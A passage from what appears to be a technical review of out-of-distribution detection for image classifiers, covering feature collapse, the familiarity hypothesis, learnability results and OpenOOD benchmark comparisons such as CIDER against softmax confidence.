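Every detector described so far computes its score from the feature f(x), so a known input and a novel input with the same feature get the same score, whatever distance the detector uses and however tight the clusters are. Researchers use the term feature collapse when an encoder maps visibly different inputs to the same or nearly the same feature.

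Feature collapse limits the performance of any score computed from the features. Suppose a fifth of the novel inputs have features with exactly the same distribution as those of known inputs, and the score correctly rejects all the others. The score is no better than chance on that fifth, so AUROC can't exceed 90%. FPR95 can't fall below 19%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs also accepts 95% of that fifth.

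Neural collapse shrinks the features of each class's training images to a point, but novel inputs may land at the same point, depending on how the encoder maps them.

### Why training need not keep them apart

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using two measurements, snout length a and wingspan b. The encoder computes a single feature

z = w_a a + w_b b

Every cat and dog has a wingspan of b = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_b is (∂L/∂z) · b, which is zero for every training input, so the data never change w_b, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Once w_b is zero, an aeroplane with a wingspan of 30 metres and a nose as long as a dog's snout gets the same feature as the dog.

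Without weight decay, w_b would keep its random starting value, and the aeroplane might land far from both classes by luck. *Beyond the Class Subspace* contains a proof that, for linear encoders with many measurements and a penalty on the weights, the best encoder can ignore every direction that carries no information about the label.

Image networks are less extreme, because some of the filters they learn for cats and dogs also respond to an aeroplane. The aeroplane's feature will usually differ somewhat from a dog's, but the loss doesn't require it to.

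### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues turned this observation into a general case against detecting new classes with a classifier's features. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training on known classes rewards only the features that help to tell those classes apart.
2. A novel input may differ from the known classes in other ways, which the encoder has no reason to preserve.
3. Some novel inputs therefore get features that no score can distinguish from known ones.
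4. Even when the features do differ, the directions that matter depend on the novel inputs, so a detector built from known data can't tell which directions to rely on.

They conclude that a distance score tests whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a new distribution. In their main example, a cat–dog classifier confidently labels an aeroplane as a cat or a dog because the picture happens to contain a feature that distinguishes the two.

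To illustrate step 3, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The network had only needed to separate cats from vehicles, and the features that do this probably apply to dogs as well.

Li and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each one, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate known from novel features using examples of both, which no real detector has. On held-out images, the oracles still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes chosen to avoid obvious differences in style. They call the remaining error irreducible.

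The oracle is a useful reference point but not a true upper limit, because it can only draw a flat boundary. If known features filled a ball and novel ones surrounded it on every side, the oracle would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. In practice, the best of six standard detectors consistently scored below the oracle.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper illustrates step 4. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the detector measures distance from the true mean of the known inputs, AUROC is 85.5%. If it measures distance from a point extremely far to the left, AUROC rises to 92.1%, even though that point describes the known data very poorly. With the same far-left point, AUROC would be only 7.9% if the novel inputs had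 a mean of −2, so the best reference point depends on where the novel inputs are.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in real features. They computed the main directions of variation using both known and novel images and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle, so the features contained information that the distance score had used poorly. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is designed to discount uninformative directions using known data alone, improved results on the transformers little or not at all.

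Li and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that a model can detect novel inputs better when it fits the known data less well. They started with the covariance matrix estimated from a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and blended it step by step into the identity matrix. As they did, the model's fit to the known data got steadily worse and detection steadily improved.

These experiments support steps 3 and 4 for some novel inputs, but they don't show that distance-based detection generally fails. An encoder may preserve a difference even when its training doesn't reward doing so, and many of the detectors in earlier sections have an AUROC above 90% on some novel sets. The argument shows that training a classifier doesn't guarantee that it will preserve such differences, and that success on one kind of novel input is weak evidence of success on another.

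The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of increasing size, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. That model's oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best real detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

### The familiarity hypothesis

If a classifier has no reason to represent novelty, we need to explain why novelty detection works as often as it does. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that a detector that uses the largest logit as its familiarity score responds to the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all to the presence of new ones.

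Take a network with four features that respond to parts of a dog, and suppose a typical dog activates all of them equally.

| Input | Activations | Dog logit (sum) | Cosine to the dog prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical dog | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Novel object A, with half of the dog's parts | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Novel object B, faintly like a dog all over | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
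| Novel object C, with all of the dog's parts and wings | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

The logit can be used to detect A and B, because both lack familiar parts. A cosine detector finds only A, because normalisation removes the overall weakening of the features in B. Neither method detects C, because the network has no feature for wings.

Dietterich and Guyer first checked whether novel objects activate fewer features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation of at least 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features, and images of the other four classes had about six.

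They then tested whether the missing activations concern the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and used seven others as novel classes. Each photograph came with an outline of the object. In each photograph of a known class, they blurred everything inside the outline and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened must have been responding to the object.

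In the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, object features that normally support the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally have low activity when the object is present lowered it by another 1.1, and the other two kinds of feature together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 novel images, the object features that normally support the predicted class accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the images that were hardest to detect as novel, these features were more active than in a typical known image.

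Dietterich and Guyer also made three predictions. They first predicted that the largest logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because each logit relies on the features relevant to its class, while Mahalanobis distance weights all features the same way for every class. The table shows AUROC.

| Known classes | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 88.3% | 59.7% |
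| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette, 6 classes | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 73.2% | 51.5% |

The prediction held, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis because Mahalanobis distance can fail for several other reasons. For example, if novel objects activate fewer features, their feature vectors are short, and Müller and Hein showed that plain Mahalanobis distance can misclassify short vectors as familiar. Normalising the features might have reduced the gap.

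The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look novel. AUROC was 67.1% with ordinary photographs and fell to 54.0% when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp. A detector of this kind will tend to reject known objects that are partly hidden, such as a dog behind a fence.

The third was that a wider range of training classes would help. They chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, then trained a second network on the known classes plus the remaining 80. They still computed the score from the logits of the ten known classes. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. The second network also trained on nine times as many images, so the variety of classes may not explain the whole gain. Mahalanobis distance reached only 58.8% on the same network.

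Extra training classes probably help more when they are closer to the novel ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

The hypothesis predicts short feature vectors for novel objects, but Müller and Hein found the opposite for natural images in many large ImageNet models. Missing features may therefore explain novelty detection in small networks better than in large ones.

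A detector that recognises novelty by the absence of familiar features will fail whenever those features are present. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a photograph that contains both a known and a novel object. The known object produces a high logit, so the novel one goes undetected. They suggest first locating the objects, then scoring each one separately. A novel class that closely resembles a known one causes the same failure, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

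In *SphOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) use the familiarity hypothesis to argue for compact, well-separated clusters on the sphere. They reason that if detection depends on missing features, training should make the features of each class as distinctive as possible. They also worry about novel classes that combine features of several known ones, such as a platypus shown to a network that knows beavers and ducks. To handle these, their method also trains on blends of two images, so that mixtures land between the clusters. This may help with the platypus, which lacks some features of each class, but it won't help with object C, which lacks none.

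### Artefacts that resemble what the network looks for

New parts can still affect the score if they activate existing features. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, using artefacts such as pen marks on medical photographs. They found that detectors usually catch an artefact more easily if it resembles the region that the network relies on for its task. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

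The most direct test used chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and then added small squares covering 1% of the image. AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the heart in every training image to a third of its brightness and trained new networks. The trend reversed, with AUROC 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares. Since only the heart's brightness had changed, the effect must come from what the networks learned about the heart.

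They then tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions containing ink marks or colour charts. Lesions are reddish, so they counted red ink as similar to the lesions and green, purple or black ink as dissimilar. Detectors that use hidden-layer features scored an average of 7.1 AUROC points lower on dissimilar artefacts than on similar ones, while detectors that use the network's confidence scored 1.5 points lower. CIDER, which pushes class prototypes apart on the sphere, scored 14.7 points lower, and its AUROC for dissimilar ink was 48.3%, slightly worse than chance. These misses matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 on images with black ink.

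Colour might have been a proxy for something else, such as the clinic that took the picture, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and changed nothing else. Most detectors again did worse with the dissimilar colours.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the failure more to the distance score than to the encoder. Feature directions that respond to an artefact's colour tended to have high variance in the training data (rank correlation 0.47). Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it discounts changes in these directions. If this is right, the features do record the unusual colour, and premise 3 fails rather than premise 2. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors when tested on ink, even though the researchers had chosen those directions using colour charts. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects.

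Only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black, so the ink results rest on few red images. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best-performing layer separately for each kind of artefact, and at some layers Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than the other colours. On the larger set of colour charts, many detectors lost only one to three points. The X-ray experiment is better controlled, but it still concerns foreign marks on images of known classes, so it is only indirect evidence about new classes.

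### Networks trained on one kind of image

Hospitals, factories and satellite operators often train classifiers on images that look broadly alike. *Beyond the Class Subspace* examines eight such datasets, including tissue samples, satellite pictures, food and yoga poses. If every training image comes from a microscope, the features that mark an image as a microscope slide are the same for every class. These features don't help predict the label, so training does not encourage the classifier to keep them. The paper calls the result domain-sensitivity collapse. A network trained on tissue samples can then fail to reject a photograph of a house.

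The paper measures this collapse by effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary:

r = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

where q_i is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, r = m. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes for six of the eight datasets. Photographs of rocks and of rubbish were the exceptions, with ratios of about 62 and 13. Images within a class vary much more in those datasets.

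A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which nearest-neighbour distance fails. Split each feature into its part within the class subspace, the few directions with the most variance, and a remainder z⊥. Suppose that:

- within the class subspace, novel features match known ones up to a small discrepancy ε
- outside it, both have little length, with an average ‖z⊥‖² of at most τ².

According to the theorem, the distributions of known and novel scores then differ by at most about ε + 4τ². This difference is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

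The second term looks wrong because the supporting lemma bounds squared distances, while the score is an ordinary distance. If all known features of a class sit at one point and a novel feature lies 0.1 away from it, outside the class subspace, its score differs from theirs by 0.1, but the stated bound is 0.04. A bound proportional to τ would avoid this problem and still shrink as the features collapse.

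Even a correct bound wouldn't imply poor detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the known inputs all have distances below 0.002 and the novel ones have distances of 0.003, AUROC is 100% even though the gap is tiny. The first condition also assumes much of what is in dispute, because it places novel features among the known ones in the directions that matter most. The theorem is best read as a description of how detection can fail.

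The paper's measurements suggest that some signal survives. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed datasets, novel images had more of their feature outside the class subspace than known images did. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector intended to recover this kind of signal without retraining. The detector splits each normalised feature into its main directions and the remainder, finds the nearest-neighbour distance in each part, and rescales both distances by how much they vary among known inputs. It then adds them with chosen weights, so a small but unusual remainder can count as much as a large difference in the main directions.

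With CIFAR-100 as the known set, rescaling cut FPR95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, and the average over seven novel sets from 36.8% to 26.7%. With ImageNet as the known set, the average fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and FPR95 on the difficult ImageNet-O set rose from 64.9% to 74.5%. Rescaling helps if the encoder has shrunk a difference, but not if the encoder has removed it entirely.

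### Learning from a broader teacher

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes to prevent the loss during training. The method uses a frozen DINOv2 model as a teacher, since its features already distinguish many kinds of image. For each training image, it takes the teacher's feature and removes the directions that separate the known classes. The remainder u describes other properties, such as texture and style. A small extra network h then has to predict u from the feature z of the network in training, the student:

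L = cross-entropy + λ (1 − cos(h(z), u))

The student can make this prediction only if its features keep the information that cross-entropy alone would discard. After training, the teacher and the extra network are removed, so detection requires no extra computation.

The table shows average results over the eight datasets. FPR95 follows the reverse convention here, so it measures how many known inputs the detector wrongly rejects. "Different domain" means another kind of image, and "same domain" means the same kind of image but from unseen classes, such as a new type of tissue.

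| Features | Different domain, Mahalanobis | Different domain, nearest neighbours | Same domain, Mahalanobis | Same domain, nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 25.55% | 34.98% | 70.12% | 70.28% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 32.02% | 44.39% | 80.76% | 64.68% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | 13.94% | 22.71% | 59.07% | 68.39% |
| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.09% | not reported | 81.21% | not reported |

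The paper reports a headline gain of 12.87 points for nearest neighbours on different domains, but the figures in its table differ by 12.27. Supervised contrastive training, which makes classes compact and pushes them apart, did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four columns. Using the teacher raised effective rank as intended, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images.

Richer features help a network detect images of an entirely different kind, but they help much less with unseen classes. The teacher almost never confuses a tissue sample with a photograph, yet it is the worst of the four at detecting a new type of tissue. Its self-supervised training did not require it to group images by tissue type. Even with the teacher's help, the student rejects well over half of the known images when it is set to catch 95% of the images from unseen classes.

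Starting from a rich encoder is not enough either. When the same researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 itself on one kind of image, its effective rank fell during training and its errors tended to rise. Adding the teacher's loss made less difference here than it did for the ResNet-50, perhaps because the teacher and the student began as the same network.

### Distance-preserving networks

Another reply is to rule out feature collapse by design. An encoder is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

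L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the feature. The lower bound prevents collapse by ensuring that different inputs have different features.

Three well-known detectors use this idea. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) adds a training penalty when the network's output changes too much or too little as the input changes. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. All three measure novelty by distance or density in feature space.

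Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances. The greatest stretch that a weight matrix W can cause is its largest singular value, σ. If σ exceeds a chosen limit c, the method replaces W with cW/σ. This controls only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, which adds a block's input h to its output g(h). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, then

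(1 − c) ‖h − h′‖ ≤ ‖(h + g(h)) − (h′ + g(h′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖h − h′‖

since g can cancel at most a fraction c of the original difference.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, eight blocks in a row could shrink a distance to 0.4% of its original value or stretch it 26 times. The lower bound also can't hold everywhere if the network reduces the number of dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a ResNet-18 turns it into 512 features. No continuous function can map all possible images of that size to 512 numbers without giving some of them the same features. The lower bound might still hold for realistic photographs, which make up a tiny part of all possible images.

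The choice of input distance is a more basic difficulty. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values, while a dog and a fox on the same lawn may differ in few. A classifier has to ignore the shift, but a bi-Lipschitz encoder cannot ignore it completely. Li and colleagues point out that designers choose architectures and alter training images to make predictions insensitive to such changes. If the dog cluster is wide enough to include dogs in every position, a fox's feature can differ from every dog's and still lie inside the cluster. Preserving distance prevents exact collapse, but premise 2 requires novel inputs to land outside the clusters.

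### What known data alone can guarantee

None of these remedies is guaranteed to work for every novel input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which novel distributions matter. For example, any detector's AUROC is 75% if the novel inputs resemble the half of the known inputs that it scores as less familiar, and 25% if they resemble the other half. Premise 2 is one way to rule out the second case.

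Fang and colleagues gave the problem a formal definition in 2022. They asked when an algorithm that sees only known data can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error, given enough examples. For a classifier h that can also reject, let R_in be its error on known inputs and R_out its error on novel ones. If novel inputs make up a share α of the total, the overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

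The central condition is that, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where each minimum is over all the classifiers the algorithm may choose from (strictly, it is the greatest lower bound). In other words, being as accurate as possible on known inputs must not conflict with rejecting novel ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contains a proof that, for one fixed pair of known and novel distributions with α unknown, the problem is learnable if and only if this condition holds.

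The condition fails if the two distributions overlap. Suppose one image makes up 20% of known inputs and 50% of novel ones, and the two distributions share nothing else. A classifier that accepts the image has an R_out of at least 0.5, and one that rejects it has an R_in of at least 0.2. Each error can be zero on its own, so the right-hand side is zero. But at α = 0.5, the lowest overall error is 0.1, achieved by rejecting the image. Rejection is better only if α is above 2/7, and α can't be determined from the known data.

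Real photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap in this sense. But a detector that works on a fixed encoder's features depends on how those features are distributed, and the feature distributions can overlap even if the images don't, as happened in Li and colleagues' three-class network. Feature collapse can therefore make a solvable detection problem unsolvable.

Measuring performance by AUROC removes α from the problem, but detection still isn't always learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a separate necessary condition for learnability under AUROC.

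*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that some detection problems are unlearnable even when known and novel inputs never overlap. This holds even under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of training examples needed depend on the distributions involved. In several other cases, problems that are unlearnable under the stricter standard become learnable under the weaker one, and the paper provides an algorithm for every case it shows to be learnable.

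## What image benchmarks show about unseen classes

Known data alone cannot guarantee that a detector will reject unseen classes, so experiments are needed to show whether clustered features help. The results depend on which novel images the researchers choose and how much the detector could learn about those images beforehand.

### What a fair test requires

OpenOOD v1.5 has separate sets of novel images for training on outliers, choosing settings and final testing. Zhang and colleagues made sure no class in the test set appears in the other two. In the first version of the benchmark, some training outliers shared classes with the test images, so a method that trained on them was solving an ordinary classification problem.

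Choosing settings on the test images is a subtler way to cheat, and Zhang and colleagues list several well-known papers that did so. It can matter a great deal for a method as sensitive to its settings as PID. For tuning, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures for ImageNet. This still gives the detectors an advantage, because the remaining pictures from both collections are in the test, so the tuning images share a source with some of the test images even though the classes differ.

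A detector can also reject an image because of its source rather than its class. Many older papers used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which contain obvious artefacts that make this possible. Zhang and colleagues excluded these sets and included at least one set from the same source as the known images in every near-OOD group. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the larger Tiny Images collection, so they differ mainly in their classes.

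Near and far results need separate averages. OpenOOD v1.5 has two near sets for each known set but three or four far ones, so a single average would mostly reflect results on the far sets. Progress has also been slower on the near sets, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers designing their methods around far ones.

### Known objects hidden among the novel images

A picture from a novel class may contain a known object even if no class names overlap. A set of kitchen scenes will include microwave ovens, which are an ImageNet class. A detector that accepts such a picture is arguably right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that this contamination had inflated the recorded failures of detectors on ImageNet, and that many detectors work better than researchers had thought.

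Contamination also hides differences between detectors, because it raises the FPR95 of a good detector more than that of a poor one. Suppose that 10% of the "novel" images contain a known object and that every detector accepts 95% of those. A perfect detector then has an FPR95 of 9.5% instead of 0%, while a poor one that accepts 60% of the truly novel images has an FPR95 of 63.5% instead of 60%.

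Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image to confirm that it contained no ImageNet object. They also introduced "OOD unit-tests", simple sets that a usable detector ought to reject, but many combinations of detector and classifier failed them.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes two other sets for ImageNet. ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used for their oracle experiments, is a much larger hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. ImageNet-O consists of images that models confidently mistake for known classes, so it is useful for finding failures but less suitable for comparing softmax confidence with distance scores.

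### CIDER under the OpenOOD rules

OpenOOD v1.5 directly tests clustered features. The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence on an ordinary network and for CIDER, which trains compact, well-separated clusters on a sphere and scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance. The fifth column gives AUROC for a nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary network.

| Known set | Near, softmax | Near, CIDER | Far, softmax | Far, nearest neighbours | Far, CIDER |
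| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.71% | 90.73% | 92.96% | 94.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 73.10% | 77.76% | 82.40% | 80.49% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 80.58% | 90.13% | 93.16% | 90.66% |
| ImageNet | 76.02% | 68.97% | 85.23% | 90.18% | 92.18% |

CIDER beats softmax confidence on all four far groups, though its lead on ImageNet-200 is well within the variation between runs. On near-OOD inputs, it wins only with CIFAR-10 and loses by about 7 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The near-OOD results on CIFAR-100 varied by less than half a point between training runs, so the loss there can't be due to chance.

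CIDER differs from the softmax baseline in both its training and its score. The nearest-neighbour column helps to separate the two effects because it applies CIDER's score to the ordinary network. With this score on both networks, CIDER's training raised far-OOD AUROC by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and lowered it by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Much of the apparent benefit of shaped clusters on far inputs therefore comes from scoring by distance. On near inputs, the nearest-neighbour score on the ordinary network reached 90.64% with CIFAR-10, 81.57% with ImageNet-200 and 71.10% with ImageNet. CIDER's training added almost nothing to the CIFAR-10 figure and lowered the other two by one to two points. CIDER falls about 7 points below softmax on near inputs with ImageNet, and about 5 of those points come from the change of score.

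NPOS, another method in the benchmark that trains without a final linear classifier, shows a similar trade-off on ImageNet-200. Its far-OOD AUROC was 94.49%, higher than every score in that row of the table. Its near-OOD AUROC was lower than that of softmax confidence on both ImageNet-200 (79.40%) and CIFAR-100 (78.35%).

These comparisons date from 2023, and the ImageNet ones come from single training runs. When a training method had no official ImageNet network, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, which may be too little to rearrange a thousand clusters. But newer prototype methods show the same pattern. PALM and PID raised AUROC on scenes and textures but scored lower than softmax confidence when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the novel images came from CIFAR-10.

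The best near-OOD result for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, 82.16%, came from a network that was not trained for novelty detection. Zhang and colleagues combined AugMix, which trains on blends of several distorted versions of the same picture, with ASH, a detector that prunes and rescales a network's activations before computing its score. They suggest that this variety in training pictures teaches a network to rely less on incidental patterns that novel images may share with known ones.

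### When known images look different

A benchmark can also overstate how well detectors recognise new classes if all its known images look like the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, called full-spectrum detection, which adds more varied images of the known classes, including blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and a newly collected set of ordinary pictures. A good detector should accept all of these and still reject the novel classes.

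For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points. Softmax confidence dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%, and SHE, a score that compares a feature with stored patterns from the known classes, dropped from 73.78% to 61.21%. So these detectors react to an unfamiliar appearance as well as to an unfamiliar class.

Some of those rejections may be useful, because the network correctly labelled only 54.35% of the enlarged set of known images, compared with 76.18% of the standard ones, and a user may prefer a rejection to a wrong label. Training with AugMix, which alters the training images, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test by 8.45 points to 69.66%, the best near-OOD result, while softmax confidence gained only 2.35 points. AugMix had no clear benefit on far-OOD inputs.

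### More accurate networks can be worse at rejection

OpenOOD v1.5 tests most detectors on networks trained with one standard recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) varied the recipe. They collected 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and none designed for novelty detection. They ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight novel sets in four groups: the usual near and far sets, "extreme" sets (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing), and synthetic sets from Bitterwolf and colleagues' unit tests.

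Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting novel inputs only up to a point, though researchers have often assumed a more general link. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Among networks more accurate than the standard one, there was almost no correlation overall (−0.08), but some training recipes lowered AUROC a great deal. The next table, from *One Model, Many Behaviors*, gives AUROC averaged over all detectors and novel sets.

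| Training | Accuracy on known classes | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 77.37% | 79.02% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |

AugMix and MixUp are useful to compare because their accuracy is nearly the same. AugMix blends versions of one picture and keeps its label, while MixUp blends two different pictures and their labels. A mixture of 60% dog and 40% truck therefore has target probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. To produce those probabilities, the network needs a dog logit only log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 above the truck logit. Training on such targets plausibly discourages the large logits that many detectors use as a sign of familiarity. CutMix does something similar by pasting part of one picture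 into another. TorchVision 2, a newer training recipe from a widely used software library, combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other changes.

Krumpl and colleagues found that the features became shorter and less spread out from the standard network through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The participation ratio, another measure of how many directions the features use, also fell. It equals (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², where λ_i is the variance in direction i. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero rose more than a hundredfold.

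Performance dropped most for detectors that rely on particular activation patterns. The table shows FPR95 with iNaturalist plant photographs as the novel set. The detector ReAct clips unusually high activations before computing its score.

| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

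Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance remained comparatively stable. This is a point in favour of distance scores, but it doesn't show that compressed features improve them. Krumpl and colleagues measured compression by the total spread of the features, which differs from compactness, the spread within each class relative to the gaps between classes.

Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined the same software library's recipes and also found that the later version improved accuracy but made detection much worse. They traced the problem to certain augmentations by analysing the largest logits of known and novel images. They also tested two remedies on OpenOOD v1.5, one applied after training and one that changes the augmentations during training. Both improved detection while maintaining strong accuracy, so a more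 accurate classifier need not be worse at detection.

### Supervised contrastive training in the same comparison

The supervised contrastive network in Krumpl and colleagues' study is the one most similar to the spherical methods from earlier sections. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network, but its average AUROC was 10 points lower and its average FPR95 was 63.43%, compared with 42.05% for the standard network.

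This result is weaker evidence against spherical training than it seems, because the average covers 21 detectors and only four of them work purely from penultimate-layer features. Most of the others use logits or activation patterns, and researchers developed many of them on the standard ResNet-50. A supervised contrastive network gets its linear classifier only after its encoder has finished training, so its logits may behave quite differently.

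Müller and Hein's results suggest the opposite. With a nearest-neighbour score, their supervised contrastive ResNet-50 detected unfamiliar inputs much better than one trained with cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy network had an accuracy of 81%, which suggests that it was trained with one of the newer recipes that can damage detection. A clean comparison would apply the same distance score to a contrastive network and a standard one, and report results for near and far inputs separately.

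### No detector is best for every network

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each part of the experiment. The group of novel inputs accounted for 34%, the training recipe for 10%, and the choice of detector for 7%. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21%, and this share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors struggle.

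A detector's rank on one network is a poor guide to its rank on another. ReAct and similar methods ranked at or near the top on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop them. GRAM, an older detector that uses statistics from layers throughout the network, lost only 1.74 points on average when the recipe changed, and came second overall. It did well on digits and synthetic images, which suggests that earlier layers keep information about simple differences that the penultimate layer discards.

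The same experiments complicate the comparison between distance and confidence. Krumpl and colleagues split the known images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled, and measured AUROC for each group against the novel images.

| Score | Correctly labelled known images | Mislabelled known images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% |
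| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% |

Softmax confidence does slightly better than nearest neighbours on known images that the classifier labels correctly, and much worse on those it mislabels. Nearest neighbours therefore has a higher overall AUROC because it accepts known images that the classifier gets wrong. This is appropriate if the only goal is to detect new classes, but a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers might prefer the detector to reject those images too.

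### Predicting the right detector from feature geometry

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the geometry of a network's features can be used to predict which detectors will suit it. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The known sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They counted only correctly labelled known images, which removes the complication above. They grouped the novel sets as near, mid or far by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a large pretrained image and text model.

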